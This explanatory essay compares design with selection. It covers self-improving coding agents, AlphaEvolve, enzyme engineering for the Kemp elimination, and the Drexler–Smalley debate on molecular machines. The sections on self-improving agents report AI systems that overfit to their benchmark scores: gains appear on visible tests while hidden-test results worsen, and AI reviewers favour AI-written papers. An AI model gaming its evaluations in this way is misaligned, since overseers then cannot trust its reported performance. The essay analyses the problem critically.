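If agents and evaluators changed together, their errors could reinforce each other. The system prevents this by dividing the search into periods. In each period, one fixed evaluator scores all the agents while rival evaluators develop. At the end of the period, the system compares the evaluators on a fixed set of examples that people have already judged, such as papers that a conference accepted or rejected. A rival replaces the current evaluator only if it does better on these examples, and the system then deletes every score that depended on the old evaluator. If measurement errors are no larger than η, the new evaluator's true score on the examples can be lower than the old one's by at most 2η.

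On DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks, an evolving code reviewer added to the feedback from ordinary tests. The best agent solved 82.1% of unseen tasks, compared with 75.0% for a similar system whose evaluators stayed fixed. Both used GPT-6 Astra at its low-effort setting. Without an evolved harness, the model solved 68.8% at that setting.

The results for paper writing are harder to interpret. A panel of four AI reviewers accepted 21.8% of the papers from the system with fixed evaluators and 40.5% of those from the new one. But the reviewers differed widely, with one accepting 1% of the older system's papers and another accepting 64%. The lenient reviewer also accepted AI-written papers at between 1.4 and 1.9 times the rate of human-written ones. Iacob and colleagues corrected this bias by rewarding new reviewers for rejecting AI-written papers that an earlier reviewer had accepted,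 and the resulting reviewer treated the two kinds about equally. No human reviewer read any of the papers, so the higher acceptance rate doesn't show that the new system's papers were better science.

In proof writing, the evolved system averaged 4.33 points out of 7, and an existing hand-made system averaged 4.07. This apparent lead depended on the evolved system's own grader, which had evolved alongside it. Without that grader on the panel, the evolved system averaged 4.03 and the hand-made one 4.08.

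A system that evolves its evaluator can therefore improve further, but it still needs an outside standard. The new evaluator is selected using people's earlier verdicts, so it inherits any mistake those verdicts share.

### Improving without a score

*Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong and colleagues, November 2026) describes ELITE, a system that improves itself without using task scores. In each generation, the agent examines its own code for weaknesses, proposes seven improvements and builds each one separately. The language model then reads all seven versions, works out which changes fit together, and writes a single successor that combines them. Automatic checks confirm that the successor starts, has the right connections and can use its tools, but no version attempts a programming task until the whole process is over.

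The experimenters then compared it with the two older systems, which had used their scores on 60 SWE-bench Pro tasks to guide their search. None of the systems had used the other two benchmarks.

| System | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 60.0% | 64.0% | 64.0% |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 86.7% | 63.3% | 62.7% |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 88.3% | 65.3% | 64.7% |
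| ELITE | 85.6% | 73.3% | 69.3% |
| ELITE, but keeping the version with the best Pro score | 91.7% | 70.0% | 62.0% |
| ELITE without automatic checks | 59.4% | 51.3% | 45.3% |

The systems that selected by score did best on the tasks that supplied the score and gained almost nothing elsewhere. The fifth row is the strongest evidence, because that version differs only in how the successor is chosen. Selecting by score raised the result on the measured tasks by six points and lowered it on the other two benchmarks. The size of the effect is uncertain, because that version was run only once and the original Darwin Gödel Machine's gains did carry over to a second benchmark. But the pattern is what one would expect if selection rewards skill at the particular test as well as skill at programming.

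With the same inexpensive model, ELITE's run took about five hours and $8, while the Darwin Gödel Machine's took 43 hours and $45.

The system still evaluates changes using the language model's knowledge of what makes code work, which is closer to deliberate design than to evolution. The model's predictions of what will work are good but not reliable. In one run of ten generations, five successors passed the checks. Later tests showed that performance had risen from 60.0% to 86.7% overall but had fallen twice along the way, and the system didn't detect either fall. It can therefore improve itself without being able to tell whether a particular change is an improvement.

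### What natural selection uses instead

A benchmark score is a proxy for something else that people want. The Darwin Gödel Machine uses the score as a proxy for programming skill, and programming skill as a proxy for skill at self-improvement. A change can raise the score without improving either skill. Natural selection does not have this problem, because reproduction is the criterion itself and not a proxy for some further goal.

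Organisms also rely on substitutes. Newly hatched sea turtles find the water by crawling towards the brightest part of the horizon, which worked until people put lamps behind the beaches. Hatchlings that crawl towards the lamps usually die, so selection can correct the rule, but only over many generations.

Selection in a large population can also act on smaller differences than benchmarks can detect. If two equally good agents each try a different set of 200 tasks and solve about half, their scores will differ by five percentage points or more about a third of the time. Selection can favour an advantage of a tenth of a percentage point, because it tests every member of the population in every generation.

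This accuracy takes a long time to achieve, because each trial lasts a lifetime. A trial also tests the whole animal at once, so a useful mutation can disappear because its carrier was unlucky or had an unrelated defect. A self-editing program can discard a failed copy within minutes and keep the original.

Natural selection's criterion, reproductive success, can't be turned to another purpose. An engineer who wants working code, or a farmer who wants milk, has to add a measurement, which may again differ from what they want. In the twentieth century, dairy breeders selected bulls largely for the milk yield of their daughters. Yields rose enormously, but the cows became harder to get pregnant. Breeders later added fertility to the index they use to rank bulls, which they could do because they knew they wanted more from a cow than milk.

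## What happens when design and evolution are set the same task?

In enzyme chemistry and programming, people have used design and selection on the same task and measured the results in the same units. These fields therefore allow a fairer comparison of design and evolution than eyes and cameras, which reveal little because they have different jobs.

### One reaction, several enzymes

An enzyme is a chain of amino acids, often a few hundred long, that folds into a shape with a pocket, called the active site, where the reaction takes place. Chemists often test ways of making enzymes on the Kemp elimination, a reaction in which the enzyme pulls a proton off a small molecule and one of the molecule's rings opens. Biologists know of no natural enzyme that evolved for this reaction, so neither designers nor breeders of enzymes can copy an existing one.

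The Kemp elimination needs only a base, a chemical group that takes up a proton, but making the reaction fast is much harder. An enzyme speeds up a reaction by holding the transition state, the short-lived arrangement partway through, more tightly than it holds the starting molecule. *Enzyme Enhancement Through Computational Stability Design Targeting NMR-Determined Catalytic Hotspots* explains that in the Kemp elimination the two are so alike that it is difficult to favour one over the other.

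Chemists measure an enzyme's efficiency by a ratio called k<sub>cat</sub>/K<sub>M</sub>. When the starting material is scarce, multiplying this ratio by the material's concentration gives the number of molecules that each enzyme converts per second. At a concentration of one millionth of a mole per litre, an enzyme with an efficiency of 12 converts about one molecule a day, while one with an efficiency of 100,000, typical of natural enzymes, converts one every ten seconds. When the material is plentiful, an enzyme reaches its top speed, k<sub>cat</sub>, which is about ten molecules per second for a typical natural enzyme.

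In 2008 chemists published the first computer-designed enzymes for the reaction. They began with an ideal arrangement of a few amino acids around the transition state. Software then searched known proteins for one that could hold this arrangement and chose the rest of the pocket to fit. Only eight of the 59 final designs showed any activity, according to *Recent advances in rational approaches for enzyme engineering*.

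Other researchers then improved these enzymes by directed evolution. They copied an enzyme's gene with deliberate errors, put the mutant genes into bacteria, and measured the activity of each resulting protein. The best mutants became the parents of the next round. The table shows the efficiency of several enzymes before and after improvement, including one from 2025 that researchers improved without directed evolution.

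| Enzyme | As first designed | After improvement | How researchers improved it |
|---|---|---|---|
| KE07 | 12 | 2,600 | Random mutation and selection |
| KE59 | 163 | up to 600,000 | Stabilising mutations and 16 rounds of directed evolution |
| HG3 | 430 | 230,000 | 17 rounds of directed evolution |
| Des27 | 130 | 12,700, then 123,000 | Redesign by computer, then one further change |

Directed evolution needs some activity to start from, because selection cannot rank mutants that all do nothing. The designers supplied that activity, and selection then increased it 200- to 4,000-fold.

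### What the designers had missed

HG3 is the clearest example of what selection added. Its top speed rose from 0.68 to 700 molecules per second, and the final enzyme, HG3.17, differed from it by 17 mutations. *Ensemble-based enzyme design can recapitulate the effects of laboratory directed evolution* reports that eleven of these were in or near the active site, and that eight were at positions that software had already optimised during the original design. At those eight positions, the software had therefore picked amino acids that worked less well than their replacements.

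The idea behind the design was sound. *Use of an Improved Matching Algorithm to Select Scaffolds for Enzyme Design* points out that the evolved active site resembles the ideal one the designers had aimed for. In the original design, the transition state could sit in the pocket in more than one way, and the hydrogen bonds meant to hold it were unstable. Selection produced a pocket that held it firmly. One important change was at position 50, where the amino acid was replaced twice, ending with glutamine, which stabilizes the negative charge that builds up during the reaction.

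These small errors mattered because an enzyme can lose most of its efficiency if its key groups are out of place by a few tenths of an ångström, a fraction of the width of an atom. Proteins also flex, but early design software usually kept the backbone fixed. *The evolution of multiple active site configurations in a designed enzyme* describes evidence that mutations far from the active site can change how much time a protein spends in each shape. Selection could work without a theory of these effects because each test measured the whole moving protein.

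### The 2025 designs

In *Complete computational design of high-efficiency Kemp elimination enzymes*, Listov, Vos and colleagues tried to reach the same level without breeding. Their software cut up several related natural proteins and recombined the pieces into thousands of new backbones. It then stabilised these, fitted the catalytic groups into each and redesigned the surrounding pocket, which produced millions of candidates. The team made 73 of them, but only three had measurable activity, and the best were no better than the designs of 2008.

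The software then redesigned the active sites of the two best enzymes, changing five to eight amino acids at a time. The team tested just 18 of the new versions. One, with seven changes, had an efficiency of 12,700, and an X-ray structure showed that its active site closely matched the computer model.

A protein of 250 amino acids has about 10<sup>22</sup> variants with exactly seven changes, so nobody could have found this one by testing them at random. Selection might still have reached it, since some of the seven changes may help on their own. But the result shows that a good enough model can make a coordinated change in one step and get it right within a few attempts.

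The last improvement came from dropping a false assumption. Every earlier computer design for this reaction had placed an amino acid with a flat ring against the starting molecule, and Listov and colleagues had required one too. When they replaced it with leucine, which has no ring, efficiency rose to 123,000 and top speed to 30 molecules per second. The software had rated leucine about equal to the original, so the tenfold gain appeared only in the laboratory. A designer's false assumption can close off part of the landscape as effectively as a fitness valley. A blind search might well have tried this change early, because it takes only one altered letter of DNA.

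Evolution is still ahead on top speed, as HG3.17 is more than twenty times faster than the best 2025 design. But design reached its result in far fewer trials, using fewer than a hundred proteins. It also relied on what evolution had already produced, because the backbones came from natural proteins and the stabilising calculations used patterns in natural sequences.

### Fixing five bugs at once

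Programs allow a more direct test of Drexler's claim about coordinated changes, because an experimenter can choose how many parts must change together. *Evolution through Large Models* (Lehman, Jain and colleagues, 2022) used a short function that reports whether the number of ones among four bits is odd or even. The experimenters introduced up to five bugs, all of which had to be fixed in a single edit. The first four bugs each misnamed one of the four variables, and the fifth changed a 2 to a 3.

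One experiment compared two sources of edits to computer programs. The first was a simple form of the random mutation used in genetic programming, which evolves programs. The second was a small language model trained on changes that human programmers had saved on the website GitHub, each with a short message describing the change.

The success rate of random mutation fell exponentially with the number of bugs, as the waiting-time argument predicts. In 100,000 attempts, random mutation never fixed all five bugs. The language model could fix them, and its success rate fell noticeably only when there were five bugs.

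This pattern may explain why the model did so well. Random mutation has to fix four wrong names separately, but anyone who sees that the names don't match can correct them all for the same reason. The fifth bug was different and needed a separate insight. The Foresight Institute's reply to Drexler relied on an encoding that would change a machine's pipes and valves together. Here the encoding stayed the same, and the model that produced the mutations linked the changes.

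The language model also had help. The function included a description of what it should do, which random mutation could not use, and the experimenters gave the model the message "Fixed bugs." In another test, they changed plus signs to minus signs in a quadratic formula, and the description didn't give the right answer. Random mutation again did much worse with two bugs than with one, while the model did equally well with one or two. But the formula must be common in human code, so the model may have recognised it.

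Neither test included selection over several generations. If a partly repaired program had scored better than a broken one, selection could have accumulated repairs one at a time. The result therefore supports Drexler's claim where partial repairs don't improve the score, which is the case he had in mind.

Lehman and colleagues also used their model in a full evolutionary search for programs that describe simulated walking robots, a kind of program absent from the model's training data. Starting from simple hand-written examples, the search produced hundreds of thousands of working robots. Human knowledge of how to edit code evidently helped to produce programs that no human had written.

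### How AlphaEvolve works

AlphaEvolve applies the same idea with much stronger models. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe a loop with six steps:

1. The user provides a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluator that scores any version of it.
2. The system picks a parent from a database of earlier programs, along with a few others for inspiration.
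3. It puts these programs and their scores into a prompt, with any background notes from the user.
4. A language model writes an edit to the parent. In the 2025 version, a fast model produced many ideas and a slower, stronger one produced occasional better ones.
5. The evaluator runs the new program, starting with easy tests so that weak candidates drop out early.
6. The program and its score go into the database, which keeps a variety of programs as well as the best ones, and the system returns to step 2.

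AlphaEvolve's best-known result concerns matrix multiplication, which makes up much of the computation in training AI models. Multiplying two four-by-four grids of numbers takes 64 multiplications by the method taught in school and 49 by a method based on Volker Strassen's 1969 work. AlphaEvolve found a way to do it in 48, including for complex numbers. Other methods with fewer than 49 already existed, but they don't work when each entry is itself a block of numbers. The new method does, so the reduction compounds as a program divides a large matrix into smaller and smaller blocks. For a matrix with about a million rows, ten levels of division take about 19% fewer multiplications than the 49-multiplication method.

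AlphaEvolve reached this result by improving a standard search program through 15 successive edits. The improved program then found the multiplication method. AlphaEvolve beat the best known methods for 14 matrix sizes. On a set of more than 50 mathematical problems, it matched the best known answer in about 75% of cases and improved on it in about 20%.

Google also used AlphaEvolve on the software that trains Gemini, the family of language models that AlphaEvolve itself runs on. AlphaEvolve found a better rule for dividing large matrix multiplications into pieces, which made that part of the software 23% faster than it was with the rule experts had written. Total training time fell by 1%, so this part probably accounted for only about a twentieth of it. The search took days, while engineers would have needed months.

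The approach doesn't depend on Google's models. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open system that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks.

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (May 2026) reported quantum circuits with a tenth of the error of earlier circuits that people had optimised by conventional methods. The new circuits made it possible to run complex molecular simulations on the company's Willow quantum processor. AlphaEvolve also took two days to find better rules for what a computer should keep in its fast memory, a job that had previously taken people months.

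*Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (Yu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which one agent rewrites an optimisation program and another rewrites the instructions of both agents, so the way the program is edited can also change. Starting from a deliberately naive program, the system produced optimisers that outperformed the best human-made ones on three kinds of problem.

### Evolution, design or a mixture

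*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes AlphaEvolve's loop as one that "mimics natural selection". Programs inherit most of their code from a parent, and those with high scores have more descendants. However, the variation isn't blind, because AlphaEvolve's language model receives a description of the problem and the scores of earlier attempts. Its training on human code and text also makes some edits far more likely than others.

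AlphaEvolve therefore falls outside the strict definition of natural selection. It isn't purely deliberate design either, because many of the model's proposals fail and the evaluator determines which survive. It mixes design with selection, and Godfrey-Smith's point about variation that is already biased toward useful changes applies to it. As the model's proposals get better, selection explains less of the result.

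Novikov and colleagues removed parts of the system to measure what each contributed. When they gave the model the same initial program every time, so that improvements could not accumulate, the results were clearly worse on both matrix multiplication and a sphere-packing problem. Results were also worse on both problems when they left background information out of the prompt, and on matrix multiplication when they used only a small model. Both selection and knowledge contributed, at least on these problems.

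Other evidence suggests that selection sometimes contributes less. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) reports that much simpler methods can match elaborate evolutionary systems. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) examined 121 runs of four systems similar to AlphaEvolve, each lasting 100 iterations. The winning program was typically only six edits away from the starting program on mathematical problems and four on competitive programming problems. Most of the other attempts were dead ends. Thompson's circuit came from 5,000 generations of blind mutation, so a chain of four to six edits suggests that each edit contributed much more to the design.

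The most common edits adjusted numbers in a program without changing its method, although changes to a program's structure were more likely to raise its score. About 30% of the lines that the models added were exact copies of lines that an earlier edit had deleted. An engineer who kept a record of past edits would presumably repeat less work. Some of the gains were also specific to the visible tests. Two of the four systems did worse on hidden tests for at least 30% of the programming problems they were scored on, even as their scores on the visible tests improved.

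People still do part of the design. Google DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), says most of the mathematical experiments took only hours to set up. But *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) found that experts spent many months working out which constraints and rewards would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. They often discovered what they had failed to specify only when they saw the results, much as dairy breeders did with fertility.

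The mixture can also change during a search. Lehman and colleagues trained their model further on its own successful edits, so that later mutations were better than earlier ones. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) mentions a newer system, TTT-Discover, that adapts its model to the particular problem, whereas AlphaEvolve leaves its models unchanged.

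### When each method works better

The quality of the designer's model matters most. In 2008 the model was good enough to produce a weak enzyme but not to place atoms precisely, so most of the improvement came from selection. By 2025 it was good enough to pick a handful of promising candidates out of millions, but it still missed the tenfold gain from leucine. When a model can narrow the options but not pick the best one, a few well-chosen trials are likely to do better than pure calculation or blind search.

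The longer each test takes, the more useful it is to have a model that proposes good edits. Suppose a language model takes 30 seconds to propose an edit and one edit in 50 helps, while random mutation takes no time and one mutation in 10,000 helps. If a test takes a hundredth of a second, finding an improvement takes an average of 100 seconds with random mutation and 25 minutes with the language model. If a test takes an hour, it takes about two days with the language model and more than a year with random mutation. On these assumptions, the language model is faster whenever a test takes longer than about 0.15 seconds.

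FunSearch, AlphaEvolve's predecessor, used smaller models and needed millions of proposals, so each test had to finish within about 20 minutes on one processor. AlphaEvolve needs only thousands, which makes it practical to use around 100 hours of computing on a single test. It still needs an automatic test, so it cannot handle tasks that require experiments by hand. Similarly, directed evolution works only for reactions that a laboratory can measure in many samples at once.

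The success of blind selection also depends on the shape of the fitness landscape. It does well where many single changes help, and the Kemp elimination seems to offer several routes to a better enzyme. In *Enriching productive mutational paths accelerates enzyme evolution*, researchers started again from HG3 but filtered the mutations first to favour productive ones. They reached a highly active enzyme in five rounds instead of 17. It had 16 mutations, and only one of them, the glutamine at position 50, was also in HG3.17. Unfiltered selection was slower but had also found a good route. In the five-bug test, by contrast, no route of single rewarded steps existed, and random mutation failed completely.

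Random mutation still has a clear advantage over language models on problems unlike any that people have solved. Lehman and colleagues note that a language model helps little when the right program is far from its training data, while random mutation can in principle search any space, however slowly. A model trained on engineers' circuits would probably have suggested adding a clock to tell Thompson's two tones apart, whereas random mutation led to a circuit that worked without one.

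## Do engineers' design rules hold at the scale of molecules?

Real proteins flex, which is one reason the first designed enzymes worked poorly. Drexler hoped to avoid this problem by building molecular machines from stiff materials such as diamond. In *Nanosystems* (1992) he applied the usual calculations for gears, bearings and robot arms to parts a few nanometres across. A nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre, roughly the width of four metal atoms. Drexler argued that designers can produce tightly fitted machines that selection cannot, but this matters little in practice if such machines would not work.

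Small machines are attractive because they can work fast. If an arm is a millionth as long and its tip moves just as fast, each stroke takes a millionth of the time. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Eric Drexler, January 23, 2015* (2015) describes Drexler's example of a factory where tiny conveyors carry molecules one nanometre apart at ten centimetres per second. A device fed by such a conveyor could perform 100 million reactions per second. Drexler reduced this to one million to allow for the rest of the machinery, and still estimated that a factory a metre across could make the parts for another in about 1,000 seconds.

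### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

Garfinkel (1990), in *Critique of Nanotechnology*, reported early objections from several chemists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. A molecular arm could probably pick up a single atom, because lone atoms bond to almost anything, but releasing it might take more energy than the machine had. Robert Silby, a professor there, complained that Drexler treated molecules as solid parts, when they bend and vibrate. Drexler replied in the same magazine that his wording had sometimes suggested building atom by atom, but he meant that a machine would position reactive groups of atoms to within a tenth of a nanometre, and that each reaction would add one or several atoms to the product.

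The best-known critic was Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the discovery of fullerenes, which are hollow cages of carbon atoms. In Scientific American's *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots*, which appeared in 2001, he predicted that Drexler's molecular robots would never arrive. He gave two reasons:

- **Fat fingers.** When an atom forms a bond, the atoms around it shift too. A machine that controlled the reaction would need a finger for each of them, and since fingers also consist of atoms, there would not be room for them all.
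- **Sticky fingers.** An atom that bonds to a finger firmly enough for the finger to carry it may not let go at its destination.

### The 2003 exchange

Two years later Drexler challenged Smalley in an open letter. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduced the resulting exchange of four letters. In his first letter, Drexler said that he had never proposed fingers and that his machines, like enzymes and ribosomes, would bring reactive molecules together in the right position and let them react.

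Smalley took the comparison with enzymes literally. Enzymes need water, he wrote, and living things cannot make silicon crystals, steel, or most of the other materials that modern technology relies on. He argued that Drexler's machine either worked in water and could make little besides "rock, wood, flesh, and bone", or needed a kind of chemistry that nobody had discovered. Smalley also asked how the machine would detect its errors and replace its damaged tools.

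Drexler answered that his factories would contain no enzymes and no water. Computer-controlled conveyors and arms would carry the molecules. The machines would not need to hold each atom during a reaction, because atoms stay bonded to their neighbours. Mechanical positioning would also prevent most unwanted reactions, since molecules would meet only where the machines put them. If a reaction gave the wrong product, the engineer could change the angle at which the molecules met, use different molecules, or choose a different product to make.

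In the last letter Smalley conceded that pushing two molecules together would cause a reaction, but "most of the time it won't be the reaction you want". Many atoms move during a reaction, and the result depends on the path they all take, but an arm controls only a few directions of movement. He suspected that very few reactions would work reliably this way.

Drexler had the stronger argument about fingers. Ordinary chemistry works without anyone holding the atoms, and Smalley ignored the bonds inside larger building blocks when he claimed that such blocks would need even more fingers. Smalley was also wrong that enzymes work only in water, since chemists had shown in the 1980s that some work in organic solvents with hardly any water. But Drexler himself had introduced the comparison with enzymes, and he dropped it once Smalley asked what it implied.

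Neither man properly addressed the other's best point. Smalley did not explain why keeping molecules apart until the right moment would fail to prevent side reactions, and Drexler did not list reactions that would work. The magazine printed Drexler's drawing of one such reaction, in which a tool pushes a carbon atom into a strained bond, twists by 90 degrees to break one of the tool's own bonds and pulls to break the other, but neither man discussed it in his letters. Drexler mostly referred Smalley to *Nanosystems* on the subject of mistakes and broken parts. The Foresight Institute later reported that Smalley now agreed that assemblers could do precise chemistry with tools like enzymes. Smalley had written that only about machines that work in water, which were not what Drexler wanted to build.

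What remained was a question about how many reactions work, and only experiments could settle it. In 2003 hardly any existed.

### Machines that use the jostling

In *Soft Machines* (2004), the physicist Richard Jones accepted that molecular machines are possible, since cells are full of them, but argued that three features of the molecular world make small copies of ordinary machines a poor choice.

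At the scale of molecules, heat keeps everything moving. A protein five nanometres across, floating in water, drifts its own width in about a twenty-millionth of a second. Water also behaves like thick syrup at this scale, so a bacterium that stops swimming coasts for less than the width of an atom. Surfaces also stick together, because a part a millionth as long has a million times as much surface for its volume. Forces that an engineer can ignore in a car engine therefore become strong enough to jam a machine.

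Cells make use of molecules' random motion and stickiness. Random motion delivers molecules to where the cell needs them, without conveyors. Proteins fold into shape largely because their oily parts stick together and avoid water. Thermal motion carries many molecular motors forward, and the motors then use chemical fuel to keep from slipping back. A conventional engineer would try to suppress these effects, a contrast Bensaude-Vincent set out in her table. Jones thought engineers would get further by copying the cell.

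This case is strongest against the nanosubmarine, a craft smaller than a red blood cell that appeared in many early illustrations. Garfinkel describes it swimming through a patient's arteries and drilling away fatty deposits. It would have to steer through fluid that acts like syrup at that scale, while water molecules knocked it about and blood proteins stuck to its hull. The inside of Drexler's factory would be a dry vacuum, so viscosity would not affect it, but thermal motion would, because solid parts vibrate even in a vacuum. Stickiness could be worse there, since clean, dry surfaces with unsatisfied bonds will join permanently if they touch.

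### The reply from the mechanical engineers

Freitas and Merkle reply that engineers have known about stickiness from the beginning. In 1959 the physicist Richard Feynman, whose lecture inspired much of the field, suggested running tiny bearings dry. In 1987 Drexler studied how a bearing's symmetry affects its friction. If the inner ring has ten bumps and the outer ring has ten hollows, all the bumps drop into hollows at once and the bearing sticks. With eleven hollows, some bumps are always climbing while others descend, so the forces nearly cancel. The bearing still has some drag when it turns, but it takes very little force to start it.

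Freitas and Merkle also cite simulations of molecular gears and pumps by groups at NASA and Caltech, in which the devices kept working well above their design speeds. And they cite an experiment in which John Cumings and Alex Zettl slid one carbon nanotube inside another almost without friction. This is good evidence that surfaces don't have to stick just because they are small. But it applies only to surfaces with every atom in place, and nobody could make a whole machine out of those. Freitas and Merkle's other main example, the motors, bearings and ratchets in cells, is weaker evidence because those parts are soft.

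Defenders of molecular robot arms have a better answer to the charge that these are naive copies of large ones, which is that an arm is a sensible shape for reaching things at any scale. Suppose a machine needs to move a part over a range of 100 nanometres. The crystals that move the tip of a scanning microscope change length by about 1% under a voltage, so a crystal would have to be 10,000 nanometres long to do this. A jointed arm could cover the same range with a length of 200 or 300 nanometres.

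By 2015 Drexler was recommending a route that begins with soft machines. The Open Philanthropy notes describe a device like a 3D printer that would assemble itself from biological molecules, work in solution and move in steps of about a nanometre. It would build stiffer devices, which would build still stiffer ones, until dry factories became possible. Drexler advised keeping the solvent for as long as possible, because random motion carries molecules to the assembly site and turns them to every angle, which a dry factory would need complicated machinery to do. Jones's view of how to start is similar, but he has a different end goal.

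### How far a tool wanders

One part of the dispute has an exact answer. The tip of a molecular tool behaves like a weight on a spring, and heat makes it tremble. Physics gives each direction of movement an average thermal energy of ½kT, where T is the absolute temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. A spring with stiffness s stores an energy of ½sx² when the tip is a distance x from its resting place. Setting the two equal gives the typical error in position:

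σ = √(kT/s)

At room temperature (about 300 K), kT is 4.1 × 10<sup>-21</sup> joules. A stiffness of 10 newtons per metre (N/m) means a force of ten billionths of a newton moves the tip by one nanometre. The table gives σ for a tool of that stiffness and for one a hundred times softer.

| Stiffness | Room temperature (300 K) | Liquid nitrogen (77 K) | Liquid helium (4 K) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 N/m | 0.02 nm | 0.01 nm | 0.002 nm |
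| 0.1 N/m | 0.2 nm | 0.1 nm | 0.02 nm |

The bond between two carbon atoms in diamond is about 0.15 nanometres long. At room temperature, the softer tool therefore wanders by more than the distance between neighbouring atoms. Along any given direction, it is more than half a bond length off target about 71% of the time, while the stiffer tool is that far off only about once in 4,400 tries. Doubling the stiffer tool's stiffness to 20 N/m reduces this to about once in five million, because large errors become rare very quickly as σ shrinks.

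Whether a tool can be that stiff depends on its material, shape and size. A diamond rod 100 nanometres long and 20 thick, fixed at one end, has a stiffness of about 25 N/m at its free end. A protein rod of the same shape would have less than 0.1 N/m, which agrees with Drexler's expectation that his soft printer could place large building blocks but not small molecules. Halving every dimension of a rod halves its stiffness. A tool's softest part also limits its stiffness. If the diamond rod ends in a small molecule with a stiffness of 2 N/m, the whole tool's stiffness is only about 1.9 N/m, and it wanders by 0.05 nanometres.

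Silby was right that molecules vibrate, but vibration does not rule out accurate placement at room temperature if the tool is stiff all the way to its tip. The formula does not cover what happens once the tip arrives. The molecule it carries might react with the wrong neighbour, or the right bond might form and the wrong one break when the tool pulls away. The surface might also rearrange itself. Jones raised this last problem about diamond parts, because atoms at the surface of a small crystal have fewer neighbours than those inside and often shift position as a result.

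It is also unknown how fast such machines could work. In his letter to Smalley, Drexler proposed about a million reactions per second for each device. Molecules vibrate more than a trillion times per second, so even at that pace the reacting groups would meet in the right position about a million times before the arm moved on. The figure is therefore plausible for a reaction with a low enough energy barrier, but no one has run a machine of this kind at close to that speed.

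### Taking away one atom

CBN Nano Technologies, an Ottawa company that hopes to sell atomically precise manufacturing, has now begun the experiments that Drexler and Smalley lacked. Freitas and Merkle co-wrote its papers with others, and the company keeps much of its data private.

A scanning tunnelling microscope normally has a sharp metal tip, which scans just above a surface while a tiny current flows across the gap. The current changes steeply with the width of the gap, so the microscope can map single atoms. Researchers have also used such tips to move atoms since about 1990. But the tips are unreliable chemical tools, because researchers seldom know exactly how the atoms at the end are arranged, and the arrangement can change whenever the tip touches something.

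*Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues, 2025) swaps the positions of the sharp tip and the flat surface. The probe is a silicon pyramid with a flat top tens of nanometres across, and the sharp tips are molecules standing on the silicon surface opposite. Each molecule has a rigid cage of atoms for a body, three legs that bond to the surface, and a head of two carbon atoms capped by an iodine atom. Passing the probe over a molecule produces an image of the probe's flat top, where the building happens. The operator can change to a fresh tool by moving to another molecule, without losing sight of the work.

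To remove a hydrogen atom from a probe coated with hydrogen, the operator goes through four steps:

1. Scan the flat top with one molecule and choose a target atom.
2. Raise the voltage until the iodine cap comes off, which leaves a highly reactive carbon atom at the end of the tool.
3. Line up the tool with the target, set the voltage to zero, and bring the two surfaces together and apart again, going 0.05 nanometres deeper each time until something changes.
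4. Inspect the result with a different molecule.

The voltage is off during the reaction, so only the mechanical movement drives it. According to the team's calculations, the hydrogen atom's energy is about two electronvolts lower on the carbon than on the silicon, but a barrier of 1.2 electronvolts initially separates the two positions. At the microscope's operating temperature of 4.4 K, this barrier is some 3,000 times the thermal energy, so the atom would practically never cross it by itself. As the surfaces approach each other, the barrier shrinks and then disappears.

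The tool removed exactly one hydrogen atom in 27 of 28 tries. In the other try, the tool seems to have broken between approaches, and the next approach went too deep and stripped hydrogen from a large area. When the team then tried to remove a second atom next to the first, all 24 tries removed exactly one.

The aim was less reliable than the chemistry. Only 20 of the first 28 tries removed the intended atom, as did 21 of the 24 tries in the second step. Biostasis' *Mechanosynthesis*, an article for supporters of cryonics (the freezing of bodies in the hope of reviving them), gives the figure of 27 out of 28 but leaves out the misses. Thermal motion is unlikely to explain the misses, because at 4.4 K even a tool with a stiffness of 0.1 N/m would wander by only about 0.025 nanometres. The more likely causes are creep and drift in the crystals that move the probe, which the operator has to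 correct for, and movement of the gap left by a hydrogen atom, which sometimes hops to the neighbouring silicon atom.

### Putting carbon atoms in place

Building a structure requires adding atoms as well as removing them. Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026), in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, used the same kind of tool at 4 K to add carbon. To prepare the site, they used voltage pulses to remove two hydrogen atoms on either side of a groove in the silicon. They then uncapped a tool, centred it on the gap, turned off the voltage and approached in small steps as before.

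At close range, the outer carbon atom bonds to a silicon atom. When the tool pulls back, the bond between its carbon head and the germanium atom in its cage breaks, and the two carbons stay behind. The pair's free end then swings across the groove and bonds on the other side. The team arranged nine of these pairs, 18 carbon atoms, in an X. Pairs stayed in place for days or weeks.

A second tool can add its two carbons to a pair already in place, forming a new carbon–carbon bond and a four-carbon chain. The table shows a sequence that ends with two such chains side by side.

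| Step | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Place a pair of carbon atoms | 184 of 197 | 93% |
| Place another pair beside it | 71 of 73 | 97% |
| Lengthen one pair into a chain of four | 45 of 49 | 92% |
| Lengthen the other pair | 27 of 32 | 84% |

At these rates, about 70% of attempts at the whole sequence would succeed without a repair. The last step is the least reliable, probably because the finished chain is so close to the site. The new carbons may attach to that chain instead, or the growing chain may bend over and join it. Across all four steps, the most common identifiable mistake was that the tool took a hydrogen atom from beside the site, which happened nine times in 351.

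The microscope shows the shape of the electron clouds but cannot identify elements directly. Cowie and colleagues inferred the structures by comparing the images with simulations, checking how the tool's own imaging changed after each reaction, and ruling out other arrangements. For the pairs, they could also compare the images with the same structure made by another method. Nobody had reported the four-carbon structure before, so the evidence for it is a little less direct.

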